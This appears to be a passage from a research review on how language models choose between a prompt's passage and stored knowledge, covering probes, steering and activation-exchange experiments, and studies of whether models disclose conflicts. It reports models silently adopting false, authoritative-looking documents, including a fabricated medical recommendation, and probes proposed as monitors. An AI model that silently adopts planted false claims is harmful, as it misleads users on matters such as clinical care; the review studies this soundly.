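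Familiarity is easy to detect. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) trained linear probes on the hidden state before the first answer token to separate questions a model could answer from questions it got wrong on all eight attempts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC reached 0.953 at layer 16 of 32. Zhao and colleagues' source probe peaks at the same layer in the closely related Llama3-8B. The subject's popularity alone gave an AUROC of at most 0.60, so the probe was measuring more than popularity.

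A source probe that measured only familiarity would still predict the answer's source wherever models favor familiar stored facts over the passage, but it would fail where familiarity has little effect on which source they follow. Jeripity Venkata found that four of the five recent models followed a lone document almost regardless of how certain their stored knowledge was: 97% to 100% of the time for the least certain facts and 94% to 99% for the most certain.

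Two tests can separate a probe that tracks the model's choice of source from one that tracks only its familiarity with the fact. The first trains the same probe on the question without the passage. If it predicts the source equally well, it isn't detecting how the model weighs the passage. The second keeps the fact and the contradiction fixed but rewords the question, which Fouilhé and colleagues showed can be enough to change the source the answer follows. A probe that tracks the choice should then change its output, while the output of a familiarity probe should hardly change. The training examples for each source would need to vary in wording, or the probe could learn the wordings instead.

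### Whether the model detects the conflict before it chooses

Zhao and colleagues' conflict probe peaks by layer 14, and their source probe peaks at layer 16 or 17. They take this to suggest that the model first detects the conflict and then selects which source to use. The evidence for this account is weak, though it is attractive because it would allow a system to intervene between the two steps.

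A peak shows the layer where a linear classifier can most easily recover a label, not where the model computes anything. Both probes improve over many layers, and the source probe is already improving in the first ones, well before the conflict signal peaks. The two probes are also trained on different data, since the source probe uses only the contradicting passages, which are split into unequal classes after the unclear cases are removed. Differences in sample size or label noise could shift a broad peak by two layers.

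The choice of token can shift the peak layer by as much. Brink and colleagues trained a probe that learns how much weight to give each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, with the same label, the weights peaked at layer 16 when the probe used the first generated token and at layer 14 when it used the last token of the answer's name. These prompts also contained no contradiction, so a source signal can peak at layer 16 without the model first detecting a conflict.

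The source probe could also peak later than the conflict probe if the hidden state merely contains a mixture of the two answers and the model never detects the conflict. Both probes would then measure the same two quantities at a given layer, the strength of the stored answer's trace and the strength of the trace of the passage's answer. The conflict probe needs to establish only that two different answers are present, while the source probe needs to establish which will end up stronger, and that is harder to tell while both are still changing.

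Jun Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models*, provide some support for this picture. (Jun Zhao is not the Zhao behind the probes at layers 14 and 16.) An ordinary probe can't look for whichever entity the experimenter names, so they mark the entity with special tokens and train a small addition to the model's weights to process the markers. This lets them trace each answer from layer to layer. Information from the passage and from memory travels between tokens through different sets of attention heads, and each kind competes for attention only with information of the same kind. When the sources disagree, the conflicting knowledge remains present across the layers. When they agree, the shared answer gradually accumulates, and the amount determines its influence on the output.

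If both answers persist in this way, the losing one is still present after the point where a detect-then-choose account would place the decision. However, the trained addition makes this probe more powerful than a linear one, so it could be computing some of its output rather than reading it from the model. Persistence alone also doesn't rule out a separate detection step. To establish one, experimenters would need an intervention that removes the conflict signal at layer 14, and then check whether the choice changed. A weaker check that needs only probes is to test whether a higher conflict score at layer 14 predicts a different source among items with similar values of m and c.

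### Transfer from questions to code

If models represent the choice of source in one general way, a probe trained on one task should work on another. Bae and colleagues tested this with the 1B, 3B and 8B versions of Llama 3. For the factual questions, they gave the model a false statement about a country's capital or the winner of an Olympic event, then asked it for that capital or winner. For the programming tasks, they let the model write a Python function, then told it that one of the functions or operators it had used no longer existed. They counted code that avoided the removed item as following the prompt and code that still used it as following memory.

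Probes trained and tested on the same task were nearly perfect in the upper layers, reaching 99.4% accuracy on questions and 100% on code in the 8B model. Probes trained on questions and tested on code mostly scored about 50%. In the 8B model, however, their accuracy rose from 56% at layer 18 to 63% at layer 19 and 80.65% at layer 20, then fell to 73% at layer 21 and 50% at layer 22. Bae and colleagues infer that small models have no general linear representation of the distinction and that one begins to emerge as models get larger.

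The figures don't establish either part of that claim. In many layers the score is exactly 50.00%, with no variation between runs. The code set has 234 items of each kind, so a probe that gave every code prompt the same label would get this score. Such a probe might still rank the prompts in the right order, which AUROC would show, but Bae and colleagues report accuracy.

The 8B model's peak of 73% at layer 21 is unlikely to be chance variation between runs, because scores rose together at four neighbouring layers. It is still hard to interpret, because at layer 23 of the 3B model the probe scored 28%, about as far below 50% as the peak is above it. A direction learned from questions can evidently separate code prompts strongly but get the labels backwards. With three models and dozens of layers tested, one strong result in the right direction is weak evidence of a shared representation.

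It is also doubtful that these are source probes. Bae and colleagues describe the label as the kind of knowledge behind the answer, but they list their question data as 2,269 conflicting statements and about 1,100 true ones. At the lowest layer the probes score 66% to 67%, about what a probe would score by always answering "conflicting". The code data also suggest that the label is not the source. The 1B model kept using the removed item in 83% to 95% of cases, depending on the type of conflict, so if the label were the source, a constant guess would score in that range, but the lowest-layer probe scored only 64%. The probes may well separate contradicting prompts from ordinary ones, in which case the transfer result belongs with the results on conflict probes.

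If the label is the source after all, the topic of the question can explain the near-perfect scores on questions. Given a plain false statement, the 8B model answered from memory on 99% of capitals, but on Olympic winners it followed the statement on 77% of items and its memory on 9%. A probe that only recognised whether a question was about geography or sport would therefore be about 95% accurate.

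The first generated token comes too late to allow a prediction when the answer is one word. It could still allow one in code, where a program's first token usually comes well before the function call that decides the label.

*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) also reports weak transfer, in causal experiments. The paper warns that differences in prompt sampling or activation scale could produce weak transfer even if the tasks share a non-linear representation.

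### Training without a conflict

Brink and colleagues object to using conflicts at all. They argue that when a prompt contains a contradiction, a probe may learn how the model resolves contradictions instead of where its answer comes from. Their dataset, AttriWiki, is built from 20,000 Wikipedia pages and makes only one source available at a time. For each named person, place or thing, they use three kinds of prompt to test whether the model can supply the name without the page. If any prompt succeeds, GPT-4o-mini deletes the name from the passage, and the model has to complete a sentence about it from memory. If all three fail, the name stays in the passage for the model to copy, and GPT-4o-mini deletes some other name so that both kinds of passage have gaps.

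The dataset had 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Linear probes that combined all layers reached a macro-F1 of 0.91 to 0.92 at the first generated token and 0.94 to 0.96 at the last token of the name. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passage scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the two kinds of passage differ somewhat in vocabulary.

The first generated token is nearly always the beginning of the name, so these are attributions of an answer already in progress. The passage text is too weak a baseline for them, because someone who has the answer can check whether it occurs in the passage. On AttriWiki, that check would reveal the source almost every time. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) shows how strong a baseline the answer can be. In its experiments on whether hidden states reveal knowledge that a model's answers conceal,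 ten simple features of the visible answer matched or beat the hidden-state probes.

The design also ties the source to familiarity, since every answer from memory is a known fact and every copied answer is an unknown one. Brink and colleagues helped separate these possibilities by testing the linear probe outside Wikipedia. SQuAD questions come with a paragraph that contains the answer, while WebQuestions provides only the questions.

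| Test | Can the model answer unaided? | Is the answer in the passage? | Probe's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, unknown facts | No | Yes | "Passage" on 92% to 99.6% |
| WebQuestions | Assumed | No passage | "Memory" on 96% to 99.6% |
| SQuAD, known facts with an unrelated paragraph | Yes | No | "Memory" on 92% |
| SQuAD, known facts with the original paragraph | Yes | Yes | "Passage" on 87% |

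The last row is good evidence that the probe isn't detecting familiarity, because the model knows these facts and the probe still outputs "passage". The third row shows that the probe doesn't simply respond to the presence of a paragraph. But in all four rows, the probe outputs "passage" only when the answer occurs in the passage, so a probe that just detected repeated words would produce the same results.

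Brink and colleagues tested whether repetition of the answer in the passage could explain their probes' accuracy. When they used paragraphs that contain the right answer in an unrelated setting, the linear probe's accuracy fell to 72% and a small neural network's fell to 54%. Repetition therefore explains much of the network's performance and some of the linear probe's. The remainder could be a real signal of the answer's source. The test is ambiguous, though, because a model may actually copy a word from an unrelated sentence.

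Although its training data contained no contradictions, the probe also did well on the ParaRel conflicts, scoring 0.77 to 0.81 against 0.64 to 0.76 for the method of Tighidet and colleagues. Brink and colleagues conclude that training without conflicts is preferable, but the comparison isn't equal. Their probe uses a token from the answer and all the layers together, while the older one uses the last token of the prompt and a single layer. The new probe did poorly in every model on corporate facts, which AttriWiki barely contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 0.63 on these facts, against 0.76 for the older method.

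Brink and colleagues then tested whether the model makes more errors when it relies on the wrong source. They gave the model known facts with unrelated paragraphs, where it should use memory, and unknown facts with the right paragraph, where it should use the text. In relative terms, errors were up to about 70% more frequent when the probe indicated reliance on a misleading paragraph, and about 30% more frequent when it indicated reliance on memory although the paragraph held the answer. Because the analysis identifies the source using the probe, the probe's mistakes affect both figures. The model also gave many wrong answers when the probe indicated the intended source.

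### Comparing the model with and without the passage

When the passage and the model's memory agree, neither the answer nor the design of AttriWiki can show which one the answer came from. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) defines the source in such cases by whether the answer changes when the passages are edited. Suppose a model answers a question from retrieved passages with a year. The experimenters replace that year throughout the passages with a false one and ask again. They label the original answer contextual if the model now gives the false year, and parametric if it repeats the old one.

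In five sizes of Qwen2.5 and in Llama-3.1-8B, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers were parametric. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate rose with the size of the edit, from 4.6% when the false date was 2 to 5 years off to 8.2% at 18 to 40 years and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. Some answers must therefore count as contextual under a small edit and parametric under a large one. On this definition, the source depends partly on how believable the false date is, and a probe that uses only the original prompt has no information about that date.

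Abbas and colleagues then tested which signals on the original answer predict the label. With the passages in the prompt, neither the probability the model gave to the year nor the spread of its probabilities at that point was useful, with AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.58 in the five larger models. The change in that spread when they removed the passages was a much better predictor, with an average AUROC of 0.79 across all six models. The spread without the passages also did much better on its own. If a model already gives the year a high probability, adding a passage that confirms it changes the spread little. Once the passage is there, remembered and copied years look alike in the output.

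This comparison needs the finished answer and a second pass through the model, so it can only attribute an answer after the fact. Familiarity is again a confound, because the signal mostly captures whether the model knows the fact. Among only the years that Qwen2.5-7B could give without any passage, the AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.65. Knowing the year is also a poor guide to whether the model used that knowledge. Of the 220 answers where it knew the year, 13.2% were parametric and the other 191 followed the edited passage. Of the 205 where it did not, 2.9% were parametric.

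Abbas and colleagues conclude that a detector measures the wrong quantity if it examines the model while the passage is present. Their evidence covers only output probabilities, and they acknowledge that hidden states might carry more information. Their evidence also doesn't contradict Zhao and colleagues, because in Zhao's prompts the passage and the model's memory always disagree and so favor different words. The edited passages would make a good test of the hidden-state probes. Experimenters could select facts the model knows, apply a source probe to the original prompt, where passage and memory agree, and see whether the probe predicts which answers change after the edit.

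## Intervention experiments: whether the model uses what the probes read

A probe can correctly predict from Llama3-8B's hidden state that the answer will be "Taiwan" even if the model doesn't use the information the probe found. The later layers could be computing the answer from something else in the hidden state that is correlated with that information. To test this, experimenters change the hidden state while the model is running and check whether the answer changes.

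### Why a decodable signal may play no part in the answer

We can split a hidden state h into its component along a probe's direction and everything else:

h = z·s + r

Here s is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, z is the coordinate of h along s, and r is the remainder, perpendicular to s. A linear probe's output depends only on z. If the later layers respond only to r, changing z can't change the answer. The probe may still be highly accurate, because z and r derive from the same prompt and so tend to vary together.

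*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) shows that probes can decode information a model barely uses. In transformers that process sequences of nested brackets, probes can decode nesting depth, distance, and which bracket has to be closed next. Removing the directions for depth and distance has almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the bracket that has to be closed next makes performance collapse.

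*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) finds that decodability and causal influence can differ in either direction in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the tokens covering the objects influence the model's count, although probes decode the count from them poorly. In the final layer, probes decode the count from these tokens well, but the tokens no longer influence the output. So the conflict probe's peak at layers 13 and 14 doesn't establish that the model uses the signal at those layers or any others.

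Similar models can differ in whether they use the information a probe reads. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses probes to decode upcoming words from the hidden states of language models writing the second line of a rhyming couplet. Replacing the hidden state at the line break affects the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B from around layer 30. It has no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, where the hidden state at the last word of the first line matters instead. The line break is comparable to the last prompt token, which Zhao and colleagues probe, because each comes just before the text the model writes next.

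### Adding, removing and exchanging

One test removes the direction a probe decodes from the hidden state and measures how much performance changes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) credits this test to Elazar and colleagues. Another test, steering, adds a multiple of a vector to the hidden state. If the answer changes, the vector can influence the model. But a large enough multiple may produce a hidden state that no ordinary prompt would, so the change doesn't show that the model relies on that direction without steering.

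Exchanging activations avoids this problem because the inserted value is one the model itself produced. Experimenters run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, then copy z from the first run into the second and leave r unchanged. If the model ordinarily uses z, the second answer should move towards the first. Experimenters can also compare this shift with the original difference between the two answers to measure how much of the natural effect z accounts for.

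### What steering establishes

The steering study by Zhao and colleagues provides good evidence that the middle layers affect whether the model answers from the passage or from its stored knowledge. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They found the features most associated with each source, then removed those for one source and added those for the other at the last position of the prompt. The table shows the percentage of answers from each source before and after steering towards it.

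| Model and data | Answers from memory | Answers from the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, NQSwap | 26.6 → 47.5 | 42.7 → 77.7 |
| Llama3-8B, Macnoise | 19.0 → 30.7 | 69.4 → 92.2 |
| Gemma2-9B, NQSwap | 26.3 → 44.1 | 46.0 → 73.8 |
| Gemma2-9B, Macnoise | 17.1 → 35.5 | 59.3 → 88.0 |

These edits covered several layers at once. When Zhao and colleagues edited one layer at a time, the middle layers were the most effective, and these are also the layers where their conflict probe does best. But the edits target the model's choice between sources, not its detection of a conflict, because Zhao and colleagues selected the features according to which source the answer followed, using only prompts that contained a conflict. The overlap in layers therefore doesn't show that the conflict signal drives the choice.

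They also applied the conflict probe to the edited hidden states. After an edit at layer 15 of Llama3-8B, the probe immediately did worse when they steered towards memory and better when they steered towards the passage. The two signals are therefore linked, but a separate conflict signal isn't needed to explain the link, because steering towards memory may just weaken the trace of "Taiwan" in the hidden state.

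Using the same edit to steer the model towards the passage at layer 15 made the hidden states more skewed from layer 19 onward, and steering it towards memory made them less skewed. This supports the view that the choice between passage and memory causes the skewness found in later layers.

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, come closer to steering with a conflict signal. They subtract the average hidden state for questions with a contradicting passage from the average for the same questions without a passage. Adding a multiple of this difference should favor memory, and subtracting it should favor the passage. In Llama-3.1-8B on NQSwap, adding it raised the share of answers that came from memory from 33.7% to 56.8%, while subtracting it raised the share that came from the passage from 49.4% to 55.5%. In Gemma-2-9B, the share from memory rose from 32.8%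 to 80.9%.

However, the two sets of prompts differ in whether they include a passage as well as in whether there is a contradiction, so Lou and colleagues built similar vectors from passages that agree with the model and from irrelevant ones. These vectors were nearly parallel to the original, with cosine similarities of 0.875 to 0.899. The vector from irrelevant passages had 48% to 82% of the original's effect in shifting answers towards memory, depending on the dataset. It was less effective at shifting answers towards the passage, and on one dataset it made passage answers rarer. Much of the original vector's effect towards memory may therefore come from making the model process the prompt as if the passage weren't there.

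The remaining signal may not represent conflict either. Lou and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the passage and falsely with it. Their vector therefore also distinguishes between prompts the model is about to answer from memory and prompts it is about to answer from the passage. They describe the vector as a useful control axis, not a complete mechanism.

Tang and colleagues tried to reduce conflicts by steering their multimodal reasoning models at a layer where conflicts were easy to decode. For conflicts between the prompt and the model's stored knowledge, the share of tokens in conflict instead rose from 15% to 20% in R1-Onevision and from 11% to 12% in Llama-3.2V. Being able to decode the conflict at a layer evidently didn't provide a way to reduce it there. A second method used the probe to reweight candidate tokens in favor of those it scored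 as free of conflict. On conflicts between image and text, this cut the share in R1-Onevision from 10% to 2%. This result doesn't show that the model uses the signal, because the probe helped choose the words from outside the model.

Pushing a model towards the reliable source also worked much better than pushing it towards the other one. For conflicts with stored knowledge, the reliable source was the model's own memory. The prompts included an instruction to use that knowledge if the suggested answers were wrong, which may explain some of the difference.

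### Exchanging the authority of a claim

*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, by Shih, Winnicki and Cao, is the most careful test of whether a model ordinarily uses a decodable signal to choose between the prompt and its stored knowledge. The signal is how authoritatively the prompt states a claim. One prompt says "The grass is definitely purple", and its partner says "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple." Both then ask what color the grass is. The model accepts the false claim far more often when the prompt states it with authority. The experiments compare the model's scores for 12 possible colors.

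Shih and colleagues first find the direction that represents authority. To do this, they use prompts in which the claim is true, so that the passage and the model's memory both support "green". At each layer l, they average the hidden states at the last position for high-authority and low-authority prompts and take the difference:

d(l) = μ_H(l) − μ_L(l), s(l) = d(l)/‖d(l)‖

The two sources agree in these prompts, so d can't simply encode which one determines the answer. This is an advantage over vectors built from conflicting prompts, such as those of Zhao and Lou.

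Steering along this direction strongly affects how often Qwen2.5-7B follows the false claim. Adding 4d to low-authority prompts at layer 21 raised the rate from 14% to 76%, and subtracting 3d from high-authority prompts lowered it from 90% to 6%. But d is the average difference between the two framings in the prompts used to find the direction, so changes of three or four times that size are a poor guide to what the unedited model does.

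For the exchange, Shih and colleagues return to prompts with false claims. They give a low-authority prompt the coordinate of its high-authority partner:

h′_L = h_L + (z_H − z_L)·s

They repeat this at eight layers in one run, from layer 10 to layer 24 in Qwen2.5-7B, and let the model recompute everything in between. They also do the reverse, giving the high-authority prompt the low coordinate. If p_H and p_L are the rates at which the model follows the claim before any edit, and p_L←H and p_H←L are the rates after the two exchanges, then

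gap closure = [(p_L←H − p_L) + (p_H − p_H←L)] / (p_H − p_L)

The exchange closed 68% of the gap in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B. Exchanges along random directions closed almost none of it. This is good evidence that models use authority, or something closely tied to it, when they choose between the passage and memory.

Gap closure, however, adds the results of two exchanges, so it would be 200% if each exchange made the model respond to one kind of prompt exactly as it does to the other. On average, a single exchange reproduced about 34% of the natural effect in Qwen, 28% in Llama and 15% in OLMo. Most of the influence of authority therefore passes through something other than this one direction, or through layers and positions that the exchange didn't change.

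Random directions are also a weak control, because hidden states vary little along most of them. Shih and colleagues tried two stronger controls: differences between pairs of real hidden states, with the authority component removed, and random directions weighted towards those along which hidden states vary most. In Qwen, the authority direction did about seven times as well as the best control of either kind. In Llama, it did 2.9 times as well as the best control of the first kind, but only 1.2 times as well as the best of the second. In OLMo, it did 2.2 times as well as the best of the first kind and only marginally better than the best of the second. The evidence that the effect is specific to authority therefore comes mostly from Qwen.

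Exchanging more coordinates reproduces more of the effect but makes the result harder to interpret. In Qwen, a single exchange reproduced an average of 33% of the gap with one coordinate per layer, 69% with two and 84% with four, when tested on colors of objects that hadn't been used to find the directions. When Shih and colleagues shuffled the authority labels before choosing the directions, the resulting pairs of coordinates did at least as well as the original pairs in all 99 trials. The extra directions come from prompts with false claims, where the hidden state also reflects the answer the model is likely to give. Exchanging them may simply carry over part of that answer.

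### A signal that transfers without its effect

Shih and colleagues then tested whether the same direction works for different facts. They built a second set of questions, about what objects are made of, that shared no answers with the color questions. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, again on a scale where 200% is the maximum.

| Questions tested | Direction learned from | Values copied from | Gap closure |
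|---|---|---|---|
| Colors | Colors | Colors | 74% |
| Colors | Materials | Colors | 21% |
| Materials | Materials | Materials | 57% |
| Materials | Colors | Materials | 9% |
| Materials | Materials | Colors | 68% |

A direction learned from one kind of question loses most of its effect on the other. In the fourth row, the strongest control reached 4%, so little of the 9% is clearly due to authority. The last row differs greatly because the direction comes from materials and only the values come from colors. Replacing each value with the average for high or low authority worked just as well, and mixing up the authority of the prompts that supplied the values reduced the closure to 8%. The values therefore carry over little more than whether the authority was high or low. The model seems to represent that distinction along different directions for different kinds of fact.

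This finding is compatible with that of Lou and colleagues, whose vector from NQSwap raised the share of answers drawn from memory on another dataset, ParaConflict, from 15.8% to 83.9%. They added the vector at a strength chosen to work well, while Shih and colleagues swapped naturally occurring values. Lou's vector also transferred unevenly, raising the share on CounterFact only from 35.7% to 38.9%.

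The transferred direction in the table might have failed because it no longer represented authority. A third experiment tested this with two sets of questions, one about US states and one about countries. A direction learned from one set separated high from low authority in the other almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.995. Yet swapping values along it at any single layer changed how often the model followed the claim by at most 1.4 percentage points when transferring one way between the sets and 3.8 the other way. The natural effect of authority was 45 to 49 points.

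This signal can be decoded but has almost no effect, though the comparison with colors isn't equal. The color exchanges covered eight layers in one run, and Shih and colleagues note that exchanging at only one layer has less effect for colors too. They didn't test exchanges at multiple layers on states and countries. A direction that has little effect when exchanged at any single layer might still matter when exchanged at every layer.

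A simpler result from the same experiment avoids this objection. Shih and colleagues added redundant sentences to the prompts, stating that each place is itself and telling the model to output each candidate answer unchanged. The effect of authority on the answer fell from 45 points to 12 for one set and from 49 to under 7 for the other. Irrelevant padding caused a similar drop. Authority was still almost perfectly decodable, so a classifier monitoring it would have performed as well as before, even though its effect on the answer had mostly disappeared.

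The role of an individual component can be just as unstable. Fouilhé and colleagues describe earlier work in which attention heads that promoted answers from the passage began to promote answers from memory, or the reverse, after a slight change in the degree of conflict. The combined effect of several interventions also wasn't simply the sum of their separate effects.

### What the exchange leaves open about conflict

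These results don't test the conflict signal itself, because the high-authority and low-authority prompts contain the same contradiction. A model could use authority to choose its source without representing the disagreement. For instance, it might give a claim more weight when the prompt states it firmly, whether or not the claim matches its memory. The direction comes from prompts without a conflict, which suggests that the model represents authority in much the same way whether or not the sources disagree.

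The corresponding test for conflict would pair a passage that contradicts the model's memory with one that supports it, then swap the coordinate along the conflict probe's direction between the two runs. This is harder than the authority experiment because the two passages name different answers, so the swapped value might partly encode "Germany" or "Taiwan" instead of the conflict between passage and memory. Averaging the direction over many questions would help, since no single answer could then dominate it. So would measuring something that only a detected conflict should change, such as whether the model mentions the disagreement to the user.

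### How a passage can suppress stored knowledge

A different kind of intervention traces how the passage affects what the model retrieves from memory. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) studied models that accept both text and images. A typical prompt makes a false claim, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, then names or shows the tower and asks where it is. The researchers used only questions that a model could answer correctly without the false claim in the prompt.

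Most of the models answered from memory more often when shown a picture than when given a name, but the gap varied greatly by type of fact. When asked what country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B answered from memory on 2% of items with a name and 83% with a picture. For birth years, it did so on 3% of items either way. The larger Gemma-3-27B had almost no gap and sometimes relied on memory slightly more when given a name.

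Paraselli and colleagues looked for the cause in Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Ministral-3-8B. Earlier work had found that MLP blocks in the early and middle layers retrieve facts about an entity at the tokens that name it. Disabling these blocks, five layers at a time, moved the models away from their stored answers when a picture showed the entity, but had much less effect when the entity was given by name. Either the blocks contribute little for names in general, or something about the passage had already suppressed them.

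To decide between these explanations, Paraselli and colleagues prevented the tokens of the name from attending to the passage. The model then shifted strongly towards its stored answer. When they kept attention blocked but replaced the MLP blocks' output at those tokens with the output from the normal run, most of the shift disappeared. The passage must therefore have been reducing support for the stored answer by changing the MLP blocks' output. With pictures, blocking attention made little difference, which suggests that the passage hardly suppresses retrieval.

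They propose that the model recognises pictures more slowly than names, so the suppression comes too late. To test this, they copied the picture's hidden states from later layers into the first layer so that the model could recognise the picture sooner. The rate of answers from memory fell close to the rate for names. This supports the explanation, but the first layer never receives such states in normal use, so the objection to large steering vectors also applies here.

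A test that changes the prompts avoids that objection. Paraselli and colleagues replaced the name in the false statement with a picture. All three models then answered from memory more often when the question named the entity, and less often when it used the same picture as the statement. This decrease was smaller when the question used a different picture of the same entity. Suppression of the remembered answer therefore seems to depend on an early match between the entity in the passage and the one in the question.

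Paraselli and colleagues say that attention detects the potential conflict and suppresses the MLP blocks. The suppression is well supported, but the detection is less so. The statements in these prompts were all false, so attention might suppress the MLP blocks whenever the prompt supplies information about the entity, true or false, without comparing it with the model's stored answer. Repeating the experiment with true statements would distinguish the two explanations.

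This mechanism acts at the entity's tokens, in the early and middle layers, while most conflict probes use the last token of the prompt. The passage may already have weakened the stored answer by the time information reaches that token. If so, a probe there could be detecting the result of the interaction between the passage and the stored knowledge, and removing the probe's direction at that token would come too late to reverse the weakening.

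### When accurate probes don't help to correct errors

People might still be able to correct a model's answers using a signal that the model failed to use. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Interpretability without actionability* on 400 short patient cases and messages, 144 of which described a hazard needing urgent attention. A linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's written responses identified only 45% of the hazards. Basu and colleagues call this a 53-percentage-point gap between knowledge and action.

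They then tried four ways of closing the gap. Steering Steerling-8B, a model built to route its computation through named medical concepts, corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but made the model miss 25 of the 47 it had caught. This was no better than changing random concepts. Clamping hazard-related features from a sparse autoencoder in Qwen changed no outcomes. The best method was to push Qwen's hidden states towards their average for hazards it had caught, which at high strength corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards and made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had caught. A similar push at another layer had a smaller net benefit.

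Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensate for a change at one layer, or that the relevant information is spread over many directions. But the complete lack of effect from the sparse autoencoder edit is odd, because the edit replaced the hidden state with the autoencoder's reconstruction. When Zhao and colleagues tried a similar replacement, accuracy fell to nearly zero, so they edited the original hidden state instead. A fault in how Basu and colleagues applied the edit could also explain why it had no effect.

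The gap is probably smaller than 53 points. AUROC measures how well a probe ranks cases, while the 45% detection rate depends on the model's threshold for calling a case urgent, so subtracting one from the other isn't meaningful. Basu and colleagues also scored the responses by searching for keywords, and a refined search raised the model's detection rate to 73%.

The probe may not have measured only medical knowledge. A physician wrote 200 of the cases, and 132 of those were hazards. The other 200 were real patient messages, and only 12 were hazards. A classifier that could only tell which group a case came from would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe's AUROC was at least 0.95 at every layer. Such high scores in the early layers would be less surprising if the probe relied partly on writing style.

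The most successful edit also used a different direction from the probe's. This direction was the difference between hazards the model had caught and hazards it had missed, and it had a cosine similarity of only 0.50 with the direction separating hazards from harmless cases. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about whether the model uses the probe's signal than the contrast between 98% and 45% suggests. Basu and colleagues propose using such a probe to flag cases for human review instead. The signal would then need to indicate the model's errors reliably even when the prompts change, whether or not the model uses it.

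## Observed behaviour: how often models tell the user about a conflict

A probe that flags cases for human review would add little if models already told users whenever a passage contradicted their stored knowledge. How often they do so is easier to measure than anything inside the model, because it requires only the text of the response. Most studies of knowledge conflict nevertheless record only which source the answer follows. *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) measured disclosure in GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since, and the rates may not hold for those.

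### False documents about facts the models know

Luo and colleagues started with 150 questions on psychology, economics and health from MMLU-Pro, a set of advanced multiple-choice questions. They used a language model to select the 142 with a plausible wrong option, then kept the 86 that each of the five models answered correctly at least 80% of the time without any document. The documents therefore probably contradict knowledge stored in all five models, although picking an answer from a list is easier than recalling it.

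One question describes an 18-year-old with a stab wound to the chest. He has very low blood pressure, swollen neck veins and inaudible heart sounds, but normal breath sounds. The right next step is pericardiocentesis, which drains fluid from the sac around the heart. The false document recommends thoracentesis, which drains the space around the lungs, and explains that breath sounds can be hard to assess during a noisy resuscitation.

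A language model wrote such documents from a question and an answer to argue for, with no label showing whether the answer was right. The text was then rewritten as a social-media post, an encyclopedia-style article with references, or a formal paper. Each version was included in a low-stakes request, such as expanding someone's study notes on chest trauma, and in a high-stakes one, such as updating an emergency department's resuscitation protocol. Control documents were made the same way, but with the right answer.

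Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each response explicitly pointed out a tension between prior knowledge and the document's central claim. It found far fewer responses that did this when the documents were true, as it should, but it still found some. Luo and colleagues report no comparison with human labels, and the judge comes from the same company as one of the models it scored.

### Disclosure in multiple-choice answers

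In a simpler experiment, the models read an encyclopedia-style document and then a multiple-choice question. They had to write a justification of two to four sentences, followed by the letter of their answer. Every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of the responses flagged it. GPT-5.4 did so far more often than the other four models.

That third is an average over quite different conflicts. The experiment included items from MMLU-Pro, ConflictQA and FaithEval. FaithEval's passages defend openly counterfactual claims about science, and the models accepted these claims least often. The models were misled most often by the psychology documents, which they also flagged the least.

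The prompt didn't specify whether to answer from the document or from general knowledge. A model that treats the task as reading comprehension has no reason to flag errors in the document, and a justification of two to four sentences leaves little room to do so. The rate therefore applies to short exam answers, and someone asking a chatbot for advice might get more or fewer warnings.

Luo and colleagues distinguish two ways of following a false document. In silent adoption, the response gives the document's answer without mentioning a conflict. For example, a model might choose thoracentesis for the stabbed man and explain only that the pressure in his chest needs relieving. In flagged adoption, the response mentions the conflict but still gives the document's answer. It might note that swollen neck veins and inaudible heart sounds normally call for pericardiocentesis, then choose thoracentesis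 anyway. Silent adoption was the more common failure. Flagged adoption was most visible in Gemini and Qwen.

Luo and colleagues describe silent adoption as a case where the model "never registers a conflict", but they infer this from text and recorded no activations. A probe might have detected a conflict in the hidden state even when the justification omitted it. The model may also have written about the conflict in its reasoning, because they sorted responses by the justification alone. Gemini and the two open-weight models flagged conflicts more often in their reasoning than in their justifications, so some of these models' silent adoptions may have followed reasoning that discussed the conflict at length.

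In all five models, responses that flagged the conflict were much more likely to keep the right answer. This could be because noticing a conflict makes a model less likely to follow the document, or because keeping its own answer makes a model more likely to mention the conflict. An answer that contradicts the document is hard to justify without mentioning the disagreement, while an answer that follows the document needs no such explanation.

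### Disclosure in realistic requests

When asked for a piece of writing, the models handled false documents differently. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the claim. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often than the others and, when it complied, was less likely to flag the conflict. A refusal can still inform the user. Luo and colleagues read 74 refusals and found that about 60% were due to concerns about clinical accuracy. Only nine contained no output, and some included a corrected draft.

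Higher stakes hardly changed how often the models flagged a conflict. Only GPT-5.4 and Sonnet became less willing to do the task when the text was for something like a hospital protocol. The more formal and authoritative a document looked, the less the models did to separate its claims from their own knowledge.

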